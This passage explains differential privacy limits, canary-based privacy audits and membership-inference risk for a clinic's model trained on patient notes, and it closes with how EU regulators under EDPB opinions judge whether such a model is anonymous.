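The table shows the highest possible true positive rate under both limits, ignoring δ. The last column applies when the guarantee covers single notes but the attacker tests a patient with five notes in the data. As with repeated copies, the patient's effective ε is then five times as large.

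| ε for one note | One note, 1% false positives | One note, 0.1% false positives | Patient with five notes, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5% | 0.15% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At ε = 2, the 7.4% ceiling meaningfully limits attacks on a single note, but at ε = 8 the limit allows almost perfect identification. A clinic that advertises ε = 2 per note guarantees very little to a patient with five notes. To make the stated ε apply to each patient, the clinic can sample whole patients for each batch and clip the combined gradient of all of a patient's notes.

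Differential privacy can make the model less useful. In experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, it removed most of the improvement from fine-tuning. Small datasets like the clinic's make the trade-off harder, because at a given batch size each patient's data contributes to a larger share of the updates.

### What an audit adds to the guarantee

The privacy guarantee puts an upper limit on leakage, whereas an audit measures how much leakage a particular attack can detect. If an audit shows leakage above the guaranteed limit, after allowing for chance, then the training code or the privacy accounting must be wrong.

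Panda and colleagues audited models trained with ε = 4. They inserted a random 500 of 1,000 canaries and had the attack make 100 guesses about which ones were in the data. They then calculated the smallest ε that could plausibly explain the number of correct guesses. Their new-token canaries gave a value of about 1, while random-token canaries gave about zero.

The true ε could have been anywhere between 1 and 4. Even 100 correct guesses would have shown only that ε was at least 2.99, at 99% confidence, so the test could not have confirmed an ε of 4. The models were also trained on each canary about 100 times. When they were trained on each about once, the audit detected nothing.

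Audits are most useful when the privacy guarantee is too weak to be informative. Mitchell and colleagues trained a model with very little noise and measured leakage by μ, the number of standard deviations separating members from non-members. The guarantee limited μ only to about 13,000, or to 572 under more realistic assumptions, although a μ of 5 would already allow almost perfect identification of members. In practice, the noise greatly reduced the attack's success, but some of the high-temperature canaries still had a μ above 1.35, which corresponds to catching 75% of members at a 25% false positive rate. Every older type of canary fell below that threshold, so an auditor who used only those could have accepted the model as safe.

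Mitchell and colleagues call a low audit result necessary but often insufficient for treating a model as private. Unlike an audit, a differential privacy guarantee with a small ε protects against stronger attacks that might be invented later.

### What European regulators ask

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Ireland's regulator asked it whether a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous. The answer matters because EU data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous information.

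The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and calls for a case-by-case assessment. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Each likelihood must be "insignificant" for any person in the data, given all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

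That test has no numerical threshold, so an auditor can't turn it into a maximum AUC or ε. But it applies to "any data subject", which makes an average a poor basis for claiming anonymity. If an attack could identify 18 of the clinic's 20 most unusual patients, an overall detection rate of 2.8% would be weak evidence for that claim. The EDPB also names membership inference as one way to infer information from a model.

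Regulators may require different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can use. They should also check how the developer selected and reduced the training data, whether the training method limited overfitting and, crucially, whether it used effective privacy techniques such as differential privacy. The presence or absence of any one of these measures is not conclusive, so a clinic that trains such a model needs to document both its precautions and the attacks it tested.

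Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people (Chatzitheodorou, 2026, *It's all 'relative'*). If regulators apply this approach to models, the clinic's classifier might be anonymous for a customer who sees only its labels but not for a hospital that has the weights and the patients' notes. The audit would then need a separate result for each recipient.
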